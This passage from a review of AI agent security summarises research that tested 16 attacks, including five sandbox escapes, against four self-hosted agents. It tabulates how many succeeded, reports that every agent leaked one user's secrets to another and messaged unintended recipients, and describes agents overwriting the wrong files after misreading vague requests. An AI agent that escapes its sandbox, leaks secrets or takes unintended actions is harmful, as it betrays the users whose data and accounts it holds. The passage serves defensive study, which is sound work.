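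### Treating the model like an untrusted user

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader argument for the transfer, based on operating systems rather than extensions. It compares the language model to a computer user who might fall for a trick. An operating system doesn't rely on every user behaving well. Programs have to go through its core, the kernel, to open files or use the network, and the kernel blocks whatever the rules forbid. The paper argues that the software around a model should likewise enforce limits that hold even when an attacker controls everything the model writes.

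The researchers tested 16 attacks on four agents that run on a user's own computer or server. OpenClaw is the popular original, Nanobot is a minimal alternative, IronClaw is designed with security as the priority, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment. Five of the attacks were attempts to get past a sandbox, which limits the files and settings an agent can reach. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

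| Agent | Successful attacks, out of 16 | Successful attacks on the sandbox, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw (no sandbox by default) | 16 | 5 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 1 |
| IronClaw | 7 (4 others didn't apply) | 1 |
| Nanobot (with its optional sandbox on) | 7 (1 other didn't apply) | 0 |

The sandbox results are good evidence that an old defence can work for agents. But all four agents revealed one user's secrets to another and sent messages to people they shouldn't have contacted. Pirch and colleagues think similar methods would help with these problems, such as giving each tool only the information it needs. They also want each skill to declare its permissions, so that a weather skill can't read private mail. However, they expect some users to approve too much.

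The choice of model mattered more than the argument implies. When the researchers replaced the Qwen model in OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks worked. They hadn't tailored the attacks to GPT-5.5, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often. A stronger model evidently prevents some harm, but five successful attacks are still too many for an agent with access to someone's files.

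Pirch and colleagues acknowledge that one operating-system defence doesn't transfer well to agents. Operating systems can mark parts of memory as data so the processor won't run them as code, but a language model can't reliably separate data from instructions. They recommend labelling untrusted text and checking the agent's actions outside the model, which is close to what Wang and colleagues did in BrowserOS. Pirch and colleagues didn't test browser agents.

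### Harm that permissions allow

The strongest objection to relying on permissions is that an agent can do serious harm without exceeding them. An operating system can stop a program from opening a file, but it can't determine whether the user wanted to delete a file that the program is allowed to delete. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes agents that misunderstand a vague request and then overwrite the wrong files or send information to the wrong person. No attacker is involved, and the agent uses the privileges its user gave it, so checking those privileges would not catch the mistake.

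Li and colleagues present a framework without experiments, so they don't show how often this happens. But Yan's experiment illustrates the difficulty, because permission to spend money covers both the airport ride and the lounge pass, and only the user's request distinguishes them. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient or the amount, which would help with repeated tasks, such as sending a weekly report to the same colleague. For a new task, a rule that allowed every wanted action and blocked every unwanted one would have to describe most of the task, leaving the user little to delegate.

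Despite this objection, permissions can still keep the agent away from the user's other accounts, but they protect least on the sites where the agent works. Someone who lets an agent tidy their inbox has to give it access to the mail site, and site permissions don't distinguish archiving a newsletter from deleting a contract.

For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or a way to undo the action afterwards. This would work for a deleted message that stays in the trash for a month, but not for a message the agent had already sent to a stranger.
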